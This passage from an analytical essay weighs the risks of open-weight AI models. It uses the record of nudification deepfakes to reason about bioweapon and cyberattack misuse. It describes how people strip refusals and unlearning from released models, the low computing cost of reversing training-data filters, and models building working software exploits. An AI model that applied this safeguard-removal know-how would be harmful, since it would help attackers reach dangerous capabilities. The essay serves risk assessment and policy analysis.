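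The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty on platforms. People can use a website to complain about platforms that have no removal process (FTC, 2026). The agency also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, reminding them that they must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). That duty applies to images already online, so a company could meet it and keep selling the tool.

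The bill that Ng held up as a model is still not law. The Senate passed the current version of the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, 2026, but the House had not voted on it by mid-November, when Paris Hilton went to the Capitol to ask for a vote. She has said that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The bill would let victims sue anyone who knowingly made, shared or solicited such an image for $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected to stalking, harassment or assault, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). This might reach the isolated cases that prosecutors miss, since a victim would not have to persuade the government to act. But Fight for the Future warns on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that supporters will have to start again if the House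 does not vote before it breaks in December.

Britain has gone further than the US federal government by making it a crime to create a fake intimate image as well as to publish one. In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 criminalizes sharing intimate images without consent, including fakes, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a fake or ask someone else to make one. A 2024 European Union directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize sharing manipulated sexual images where this is likely to cause serious harm.

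Some American states have moved in the direction Ng opposes. Kamachee and colleagues report that a 2025 Arkansas law lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Minnesota has banned nudification technology itself, and xAI has sued to block the ban as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), who thinks people should shun nudification apps, agrees with xAI that the law is far too broad. Legislators in these two states evidently did not think punishing users was enough.

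### Civitai and the payment processors

The best evidence for the second premise is Civitai's decision in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors, to ban models designed to reproduce real people. Civitai is a private company that runs the leading site for sharing models that specialize in sexual content. In 2024, its users trained 446,000 small add-on files that each fine-tune an image generator toward a particular style or subject. The news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the trade in non-consensual AI pornography.

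The more than 5,000 banned models that users re-uploaded to Hugging Face broke its rules too, but the site removed them slowly. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for terms often associated with this kind of abuse and found more than 29,000 models, most on Civitai. The search terms included "realistic" and "girl," so many of these models may have nothing to do with real people.

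Whether the ban reduced harm depends on who gave up trying to make fake nudes. Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles matter even when people can get around them, because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare the problem to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. The argument is sensible and may well be true of Civitai, but the evidence for it comes from films and music, not from a count of fake nudes before and after the ban.

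The Civitai case fits the second premise less well than it first appears, because the files Civitai removed were themselves model weights. Civitai acted because its payment processors threatened its business, and nobody had to restrict Stable Diffusion or any other general-purpose model. But the most successful action by an intermediary was still a limit on access to weights, and the same files remained available on another site.

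Ng could reply that banning a model built to reproduce a particular woman is very different from banning a general image generator. He would be right, and he could accurately revise his premise to say that most of the response so far has left general-purpose models alone. But law and intermediaries do not deserve all the credit for whatever restraint there has been. The version of Stable Diffusion trained on filtered data attracted little sexual use, and its developer chose to filter the data before release.

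### From images to weapons

Most of these measures would not work against a plot to kill thousands of people. Taking down a picture helps because the picture harms its subject as long as it circulates, but removing content would not stop an epidemic. Seizing websites works against people who want an audience, and someone planning a mass killing probably doesn't want one beforehand. Payment processors had power over Civitai because it was a business with customers, whereas someone building a weapon is more likely to be buying supplies than selling anything.

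The nearest equivalent to a payment processor would be a company that sells laboratory supplies or synthetic DNA. Rescorla's proposals for restricting precursors rely on such companies, which could refuse a suspicious order before anyone died. That makes this a better defense than any in the nudification record. How well it would work depends on how many suppliers check their customers and how easily a buyer can find one that does not. The Civitai case shows that a single lax supplier can undo much of the others' work, but it gives no estimate of how many lax suppliers there are.

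Punishment is more promising than the comparison with fake nudes suggests, because a law that applies after a model's release can still apply before an attack. The United States already makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological weapon, punishable by up to life in prison, so police can arrest someone who is preparing an attack before anyone is harmed. By contrast, the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies once a person publishes an image or threatens to. The nudification record therefore contains very little evidence about how well police intervene early, as they would have to do to stop a weapons plot.

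New penalties also seem unlikely to deter many attackers. Strahler went back to harassing his victims after an arrest and a protection order, though his is only one case. Anyone planning mass murder already faces the heaviest sentences the law allows, and some attackers expect to die.

An obstacle can also do a great deal to reduce nudification but very little to reduce terrorism. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people want to make fake nudes, of whom 950 are casual users and 50 are determined, and that an obstacle stops 90 percent of the casual users and 10 percent of the determined ones. That leaves 95 casual users and 45 determined ones, so the number of offenders falls by 86 percent. If only determined people would attempt a mass killing, the same obstacle would cut the number of attempts by just 10 percent.

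However, some would-be terrorists may not be determined. Righetti's estimates imply that most people willing to spend a month on a biological weapon would give up within a year. If that is roughly right, an obstacle that added several months to the work could stop a large share of them. This might make the third premise true, but the support would come from evidence about laboratory work and attackers' persistence, not from the enforcement of laws on fake nudes.

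### Learning from small harms

The fourth premise describes what has happened with nudification fairly well. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. By October 2023, news reports described high school students using nudification tools on their classmates. Almost every state had passed some law on deepfakes before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025. The Act's duty on platforms began in May 2026, and the first sentencing under the Act came that September, four years after the model's release. Governments learned from repeated incidents, and some are now trying stricter rules, but they were slow, and a great many people were harmed in the meantime.

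Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best case for relying on this kind of adaptation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare nonproliferation with resilience. The aim of nonproliferation is to keep powerful models in the hands of a few trusted organizations. The aim of resilience is to make society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, whoever has the models.

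They give several reasons for preferring resilience to nonproliferation. As the knowledge needed to build capable models spreads and the cost of building them falls, nonproliferation requires increasingly intrusive enforcement and fails if one capable developer refuses to take part. Nonproliferation also concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If society relies on a few companies to keep dangerous models locked away, it will be badly prepared when one of those models leaks.

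They also think that a model is often the wrong place for a defense, because it lacks the information needed to recognize misuse. A marketer and a criminal who plans to attach a malicious link may ask for the same persuasive email. An email provider can examine the sender and the link, so it has a better chance of stopping the attack.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026, in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI." They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They describe societal resilience as the most neglected defense against AI's risks. This version is easier to defend than one that simply assumes dangerous models are a long way off, because it does not depend on AI progress being slow.

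Slow organizational change does not necessarily favor defenders. Large organizations such as hospital networks and public health agencies may take years to adopt new tools, while a small group of attackers has no procurement rules and few people to retrain. Defenders may still have time because the attackers would have to do slow and difficult laboratory work, not because institutions adopt AI slowly.

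Relying on trial and error has a more basic problem. Punishing an offender and correcting a policy both happen after an offense, so they are adequate only if society can tolerate the harm from the first offenses. If a government needs *n* incidents before it responds effectively, and each incident harms *h* people, then *n* × *h* people are harmed before the effective response. With nudification, *n* may be in the tens of thousands, but *h* is usually one. Even if a government responded effectively after one successful biological attack, that attack could harm a million people.

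A law's effect is also hard to measure when the events it targets are rare. Suppose that a certain kind of attack would happen once every twenty years on average, and that a new law either halves the rate or does nothing. The chance of twenty years without an attack is 61 percent if the law works and 37 percent if it doesn't, so twenty years without one would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.65 in the law's favor. The effect of nudification laws should be much easier to measure because there are new cases every day, yet officials still cannot tell from the counts whether those laws are working.

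Narayanan and Kapoor can answer much of this, because governments can build resilience before a disaster. They can stockpile protective equipment, watch for unusual outbreaks and fund faster vaccine development. Natural epidemics give them practice, and the same preparations would help against an attacker who never used AI. Failed plots may also provide warnings with tolerable harm.

But a defense built in advance differs from the law after release that Ng praised, and nudification gives little reason to expect governments to build one. People were using face-swapping software to make fake pornography by 2017, five years before Stable Diffusion, yet Congress did not pass a law until 2025. Anyone who favors resilience against biological attacks has to explain why governments would prepare earlier this time. There are good reasons to hope they would, because the danger is much greater and agencies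 already exist to deal with it, but neither reason comes from the nudification record.

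## The argument that safeguards fail once weights are released

People who see nudification as a warning cite the failure of safeguards on image models. Their argument, extended to catastrophic misuse, makes four claims: that users defeated the safeguards on released image models on a large scale, that open weights were the cause, that the same will happen to models with hazardous capabilities, and that the safeguards on those hazardous models were what kept would-be attackers from causing a catastrophe.

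The weak version of the conclusion is that a model trained to refuse certain requests will not keep refusing them once its weights are public. The strong version is that nothing a developer does before release makes much difference. A July 2026 article on cybersecurity in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, came close to the strong version. It described keeping dangerous models away from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to worry less about guardrails and more about securing computer systems.

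### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI beta tested Stable Diffusion 1.0 and released it with a license and a user agreement, as well as the filter that users could switch off. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that none of these measures was a substantial barrier, because nobody could enforce the terms against people running the model at home.

Nobody knows how many people turned the filter off, because they did it on their own computers. Kamachee and colleagues instead counted what people built and posted afterwards. They searched Civitai for fine-tuned variants of three generations of Stable Diffusion, noted how many carried a tag for sexual content, and added up the results for three sexual search terms.

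| Version | First released | Sexual images in training data | Variants tagged sexual | Sexual variants per non-sexual variant | Results for three sexual search terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August 2022 | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | At least 179,345 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | At least 300,000 |

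The count for version 1.x is strong evidence that users defeated the safeguards on a large scale, but it does not measure the number of victims. Kamachee and colleagues used sexual content as a proxy for NCII because looking for NCII itself would have raised legal and ethical problems, and they acknowledge that some AI-generated sexual content is cartoon art. Two of the totals are minimums because Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search.

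The contrast with version 2.x is the best evidence that a developer's choices before release matter, but it is easy to overstate because most of the drop in sexual variants came from hobbyists ignoring version 2.x altogether. Sexual variants fell by a factor of about 200, but the ratios in the table imply that non-sexual variants also fell by a factor of about 80, from about 76,000 to about 930. The number of sexual variants per non-sexual one therefore fell by a factor of only about 2.5.

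Filtering may have caused much of that unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user as saying that people abandoned the version because it could not make sexual images. Another user complained that it also handled celebrities and artists poorly, so people had other reasons to avoid it. The researchers acknowledge that changes in the model's architecture and the community's preferences may also have contributed. The effect of the filtering was probably between a factor of 2.5 and a factor of 200, and these counts are not enough to narrow that range.

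The users who abandoned version 2.x also had an alternative in version 1.x, which was three months older and still available, so anyone who wanted sexual images had little reason to retrain the newer model. If version 1.x had never existed, more people might have retrained version 2.x, because enough fine-tuning can teach a filtered model to produce such images. The low count for version 2.x is therefore better evidence that filtering leads abusers to use another model than that it stops them.

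Sexual use rose again with the next generation, SDXL, which makes it less likely that the earlier fall was a coincidence. But Stability AI did not disclose how it had handled sexual images in SDXL's training data. Kamachee and colleagues think the company went back to including them after users complained. They base this partly on the rise in sexual use, so it cannot also be independent proof that the training data caused the rise.

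### Whether open weights were the cause

Four cases suggest that this kind of abuse depended at least as much on the protections a developer chose as on whether the weights were open. If open weights were the whole explanation, the abuse would affect every open model and no closed ones.

| | Stronger protections | Weaker protections |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | DALL-E 2: no evidence of NCII on a large scale | Grok: up to 7,751 sexualized images in an hour |
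| Open weights | Stable Diffusion 2.x: 186 sexual variants | Stable Diffusion 1.x: 37,075 sexual variants |

xAI, unlike most developers of leading closed models, deliberately allowed Grok's video generator to make sexual content. When Kamachee and colleagues collected data from Reddit in November 2025, Grok still looked less troubling than several open models. Its share of the discussion on sexual forums was 0.58 times its share on ordinary ones, compared with 1.39 times for Wan 2.x, an open-weight video generator from the Chinese company Alibaba. In late December, users began using Grok's image-editing feature to make NCII on a large scale. The hourly figure in the table is a count that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh made on January 8, 2026.

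Mass abuse does not require open weights. Grok had a capable model, weak controls and many users, and that was enough. The case also makes Stable Diffusion 1.x harder to interpret, because that model combined open weights with unfiltered training data and a flimsy filter. Anyone who blames the open weights has to explain why the training data and the weak filter would not have led to much of the same harm on a closed service.

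Releasing a model's weights limits what its developer can do once people misuse it. NBC News reported that X, the social network where people were using Grok, limited some of the sexual deepfakes after a backlash, though Grok would still make them. xAI could have gone further and blocked them for every user at once. Stability AI could not do this for copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded. The figures for the two cases do not show which kind of model has done more harm overall, because one is the number of images produced in a peak hour and the other is the number of models posted over several years.

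Open models also differ in how much of the sexual content they account for. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular open-weight video generators by searching Civitai and an archive of its models with the filter for sexual content on and then off. Wan 2.x accounted for 62 percent of the sexual results and 41 percent of the non-sexual results, while Mochi 1 accounted for 0.7 percent and 13.6 percent. Openness cannot explain this difference, because all ten models are open.

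Reported safeguards do not explain the difference either. Alibaba stated in one sentence of its technical report that it had filtered inappropriate content from Wan's training data, while the developer of Mochi 1 reported no protections at all. Alibaba's filter may have been weak, or people may have preferred Wan's videos. The causal claim should therefore be narrower than the argument requires. Open weights let people build and share sexual variants, and they make a weak safeguard impossible to repair, but they do not determine how much abuse follows.

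### Language models without refusals

The argument next moves from image models to models with hazardous capabilities. Its claim about refusals no longer depends on an analogy with image models, because people have removed refusals from thousands of language models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveyed Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 and identified 3,471 original models whose safety training someone had deliberately undone, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61 percent of those accounts published only one. Production rose from about 89 originals a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards.

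The copies make it hard to withdraw a model. One account that had posted 936 copies disappeared from the site after the researchers collected their data, but 10a Labs reports that other copies still circulate.

These numbers are approximate. An AI classifier sorted the entries, and the researchers did not check its accuracy against human judgments. They counted entries on the site, so the same weights may be counted more than once, and they did not cover private copies or other hosting sites. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a lower figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, probably because that count includes only models that carry one of three labels for missing safeguards.

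The researchers also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classed 411 as explicitly malicious. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent. These are counts of software, and a malicious program may never have harmed anyone.

Refusals are easy to remove because a developer usually adds them after the model has learned the harmful material. Unlearning, which tries to erase that material afterwards, has not proved much harder to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid the unlearning.

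The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. But a lack of skill offers little protection once someone else has posted a version with the safeguards removed.

Meanwhile, more hazardous capabilities are reaching open models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap it measured through most of 2025 was six to ten months. One of these recent models was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The US government's testing center, CAISI, reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares the model's cyber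 capabilities to those of a closed Anthropic model released four months before it.

### Leaving the material out

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning hazardous material, as Stability AI did with sexual images in version 2.x. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this approach in biology. The partial success that Casper described in his talk came from this research.

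Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on the full collection of text and the others on versions with documents related to biological threats removed. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the text in the main phase of training. A milder filter used a second program to keep some harmless flagged documents in the final phase. The filtering needed less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

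To test what the models had learned, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. The original set was a poor test because always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also ran a version that did not present the choices side by side. On that second version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated subjects.

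The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. They counted training steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples. Several hundred steps or fewer are generally enough to undo safeguards added after training, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant after as many as 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments). Even further training on harmless material quickly weakened the best of the safeguards added after training, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

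This is good evidence that not every safeguard fails as easily as a refusal. But O'Brien and colleagues used small models that they did not train to compete with the best open ones, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a weapon. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when a user supplied it, and no combination of defenses they tested resisted every attack. A determined attacker might also find a better method than any the researchers tried.

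The resistance also looks weaker when measured in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter from *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

They ran their own experiment on models that learn patterns in proteins, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their other abilities. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost of no more than about $80 for the largest model. The cost rose steeply with model size, and the largest model needed at least 350 times as much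 computing as one with 35 million parameters. Even so, another hundredfold increase would raise the cost to only about $8,000.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found a more mixed pattern in Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded from its training data the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. When the researchers trained it on some of the missing viruses, it quickly improved on close relatives that they had held back. It improved much less on more distant groups, and in one of two tests it did not improve significantly.

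Developers may be able to raise the cost further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered a model's training data and also suppressed the unwanted subject during training. They used general medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. In a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring the missing knowledge took more than 20 times as much data as it did after filtering alone. If that factor carried over to the filter from *Deep Ignorance*, a $100 job would cost about $2,000.

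None of these sums would stop a group as well funded as Aum Shinrikyo. Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology questions and documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. They add that nobody has a good understanding of how much effort an attacker would need to collect it.

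Data availability also explains why the comparison with nudification is only partly valid. Someone who wants to retrain an image model on nudity can find plenty of pictures, and Maiwald and colleagues likewise had access to the missing proteins. Filtering should stay effective longer when the missing material is scarce or secret, but image models offer no example of that.

How well filtering works also depends on what the developer wants to keep out. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can be durable when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a simple tendency such as toxic language. Filtering also needs to be done carefully, since one attempt proved ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. It may be especially difficult for cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

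### Removing a refusal does not add a capability

The last claim, that safeguards stood between would-be attackers and catastrophe, runs together two things a safeguard might do. It might stop a model from giving help that it could give, or it might ensure that the model has no such help to give. In simplified form:

P(useful help) = P(model answers) × P(answer is good enough, given that it answers)

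Removing refusals pushes the probability that a model will comply with a harmful request close to 1, but it doesn't change the probability that the model is capable of fulfilling the request. Filtering the training data reduces that second probability. It was already high for Stable Diffusion 1.x, which could draw nude bodies, so an abuser only had to turn off the safety filter. A language model without refusals may answer every question about a weapon and still get the difficult parts wrong.

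Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, illustrate the difference between complying with a harmful request and being able to carry it out. Stokel-Walker reports that the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after researchers removed its safety restrictions. In a separate test, it produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts.

A 12 percent success rate can still be dangerous when an attacker loses little by failing. If each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one working attack 72 percent of the time. A hacker can quickly see whether the code works and try again. Someone who follows a wrong instruction in a laboratory may lose weeks before discovering the mistake, and may never learn which step was wrong. The same success rate is therefore much less useful to a person trying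 to make a biological weapon.

Even a correct answer may not help an attacker much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find hazardous information with a search tool, its user could probably have searched for it directly. A refusal protects the public only if the model can provide useful information that the attacker does not have and cannot easily get elsewhere. For the refusal to be the only thing preventing a catastrophe, the attacker must also be able to do everything else the attack requires.

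Some evidence suggests that models are getting closer to this point. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. That falls well short of finding that the models would give decisive help. Those models were closed, but open ones were less than a year behind. If the companies were right to be worried, the loss of refusals on open models matters more now than when Casper first drew his warning from Stable Diffusion.

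### What developers can still decide

The claim that refusals do not last once weights are released applies well to language models as well as image models, and the evidence from language models is enough to support it without the evidence from nudification tools. A forecaster should assume that anyone who badly wants an open-weight model without refusals can get one.

The claim that nothing done before release matters is doubtful even for image models, so it cannot be carried over to catastrophic misuse. Stability AI's filtering of training data probably made version 2.x less useful to abusers, though we don't know by how much. In biology, filtering has made models many times harder to retrain than refusals or unlearning have. The computing needed for retraining still costs so little that a developer should not rely on filtering alone, but filtering may give real protection against people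 who lack the data or the skill.

The Lawfare article is more persuasive about hacking, which was its subject. A developer can plausibly sell a biology assistant that knows little about dangerous viruses, but a coding model that cannot find security flaws is less useful to the people who have to fix them. A company that trains a model to find such flaws is unlikely to filter that ability out. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for this purpose, and the model scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

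Even then, Z.ai had choices to make before release. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, and it gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Anthropic's tests in September suggest that the strengthened controls did not survive tampering, but the delay still gave the partners two weeks to look for flaws in their own systems. A longer delay would have given them more time, and keeping the weights private would have left Z.ai in control of the safeguards.

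The value of any of these choices depends on what other developers do. An attacker can pick the least protected model that is good enough for the job, just as people who wanted sexual images could ignore Stable Diffusion 2.x and use version 1.x.

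## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Because attackers can choose among models, the harm a new release does depends on what they could already use. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that posed by existing models and other technologies. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models and tried it on two kinds of misuse. They found considerable added risk for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) but little for the automated search for security flaws in software.

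### Six steps and two cases

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modeling, which security specialists use to plan defenses. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, legal as well as technical.
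4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defenses.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition, allowing for new defenses.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The table summarizes how they applied these steps in February 2024.

| Step | Digitally altered NCII | Automated vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures | Hackers, from individuals to states, search software for flaws |
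| Existing risk | Photoshop and face-swapping; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws |
| Existing defenses | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own use of the tools |
| Evidence of added risk | Vast numbers of images, and fine-tuned models of specific people that non-experts can use | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model |
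| Ease of defense | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop | Easier, because AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems |
| Main assumption | People will go on misusing models already released | Defenders will keep better tools and invest in using them |
| Marginal risk | Considerable | Low |

Both cases involve open weights, so the weights cannot explain why the two conclusions differ. One difference between the cases is what people could already do before the models were released. Few teenagers could have made a convincing nude of a classmate in Photoshop, whereas hackers had been using automated tools for years. The other difference is whether the technology also helps the potential victim. A software company can use it to search its own code for flaws before an attacker does, but a woman cannot protect herself from fake nudes by running an image generator.

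A conclusion about one kind of misuse therefore does not carry over to another. Someone who argues that open weights greatly increase the risk of biological attack because they greatly increased NCII has skipped the middle four steps for biology. For the same reason, the low rating for vulnerability detection is not evidence that the biological risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues did not extend that rating even to the rest of cybersecurity, and wrote that malware creation needs its own analysis.

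Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of misuse, one for each of seven threats, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. A study of biological risk by Gopal and others did not consider how someone might attempt an attack without AI, or compare the model's help with what is on the internet. Lakatos's 2023 study of NCII did not compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these studies could not establish an added risk by themselves, not that they were wrong. But missing evidence of added risk does not show that the risk is low, and the low rating for vulnerability detection rested partly on the lack of any known case.

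### The cybersecurity finding in late 2026

Closed models changed the baseline first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a run in which the company's model confirmed 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and wrote patches for them. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine take control of it. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model, which OpenAI had not released, also built working exploits for them,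 for about $1,280 per flaw.

Open models can now find software flaws on a large scale too. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

An attacker who finds a flaw must still exploit it, and a model's ability to do that needs separate evidence. The best evidence comes from an experiment at the research group Epoch AI, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before the fix reaches users of its Firefox browser. The researchers had GLM-5.3 work backward from these fixes to the flaws, then build a web page that could steal visitors' files. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September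 17 and October 26, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per version. Including preparation and earlier tests, the researchers spent more than $100,000. They spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome browser and failed to break into it.

GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

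Outside the laboratory, state-linked hackers and criminal groups are also increasingly adopting AI, Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*. Inexperience has also become less of an obstacle. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours, with no coding experience. More than 40,000 websites used the plugin. But a free model can have closed weights, and an attack with AI adds to the marginal risk of open weights only if the attacker used an open-weight model and would have done worse without it.

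The low rating also depended on the assumption that defenders would keep better tools, which has held so far, but by a narrow margin. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares GLM-5.3 with closed models and finds a lag of six to seven months. Defenders also have to use their advantage before it disappears. The Firefox experiment shows how they can lose it, because publishing a fix can help an attacker before it protects any users. Nobody has yet shown whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about that.

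The question is still unsettled. In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who favors open models, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. GLM-5.3's weights had by then been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of new harm. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his view, but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes ahead. He also points out that an attacker with the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the web page.

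The hacking risk added by open models can no longer safely be described as low, though the evidence falls well short of showing a catastrophe. Kapoor and colleagues may have been right to rate the added risk low in 2024. They were rating the models of the time and expected the risk to change as models and defenses improved. But an open model undermined that rating in only two and a half years, and a low rating for biological misuse could become outdated as quickly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the related point that a comparison at the time of release does not settle how much harm a model could do later.

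### Compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues allowed for several points of comparison, and the choice among them can determine the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, contrasts two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

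*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives a procedure for measuring risk against a baseline without language models. Analysts use historical frequencies and past cases to estimate how each step of an attack would go without the models, then estimate how much the models add. A baseline of other models on the market is easier for a company to apply, because it only has to compare its own model with them.

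*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the research organization GovAI, found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's framework at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding only a little risk. OpenAI had a similar clause, but promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the competitor. Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models in its comparison. This matters because an open model without working safeguards stays available, so every later developer can use it as a baseline.

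Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably, because companies know little about each other's models and safeguards. Even if a comparison is correct, the total risk of misuse stays unchanged only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can complement each other.

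They also describe a worker who works at five asbestos mines over his career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill without that mine, yet the mines together made him ill. Meta's framework allowed the same defense, because a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model." If two open models could each give an attacker all the help he needed, neither would reach that level.

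### How small increases add up

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that risk can compound over successive releases even when each increase looks acceptable. Suppose that ten releases each add 10 percent to the level of risk that the previous one left behind. The final level is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59

times the original.

| Releases so far | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
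|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 | 10 percent | 21 percent |
| 5 | 10 percent | 61 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 159 percent |

If a regulator blocked any release that added more than 20 percent, all ten releases would pass under a post-AI baseline, but the second would already fail under a pre-AI baseline. A developer could also pass the post-AI test by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

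The example assumes that every release gives attackers something new. If ten companies released nearly identical models, the first might raise the risk by 10 percent and the other nine might add almost nothing. The example also leaves out improvements in defense. Society could hold the risk steady by cutting it by about 9 percent after each release, which might be possible for hacking because the same models help fix software flaws.

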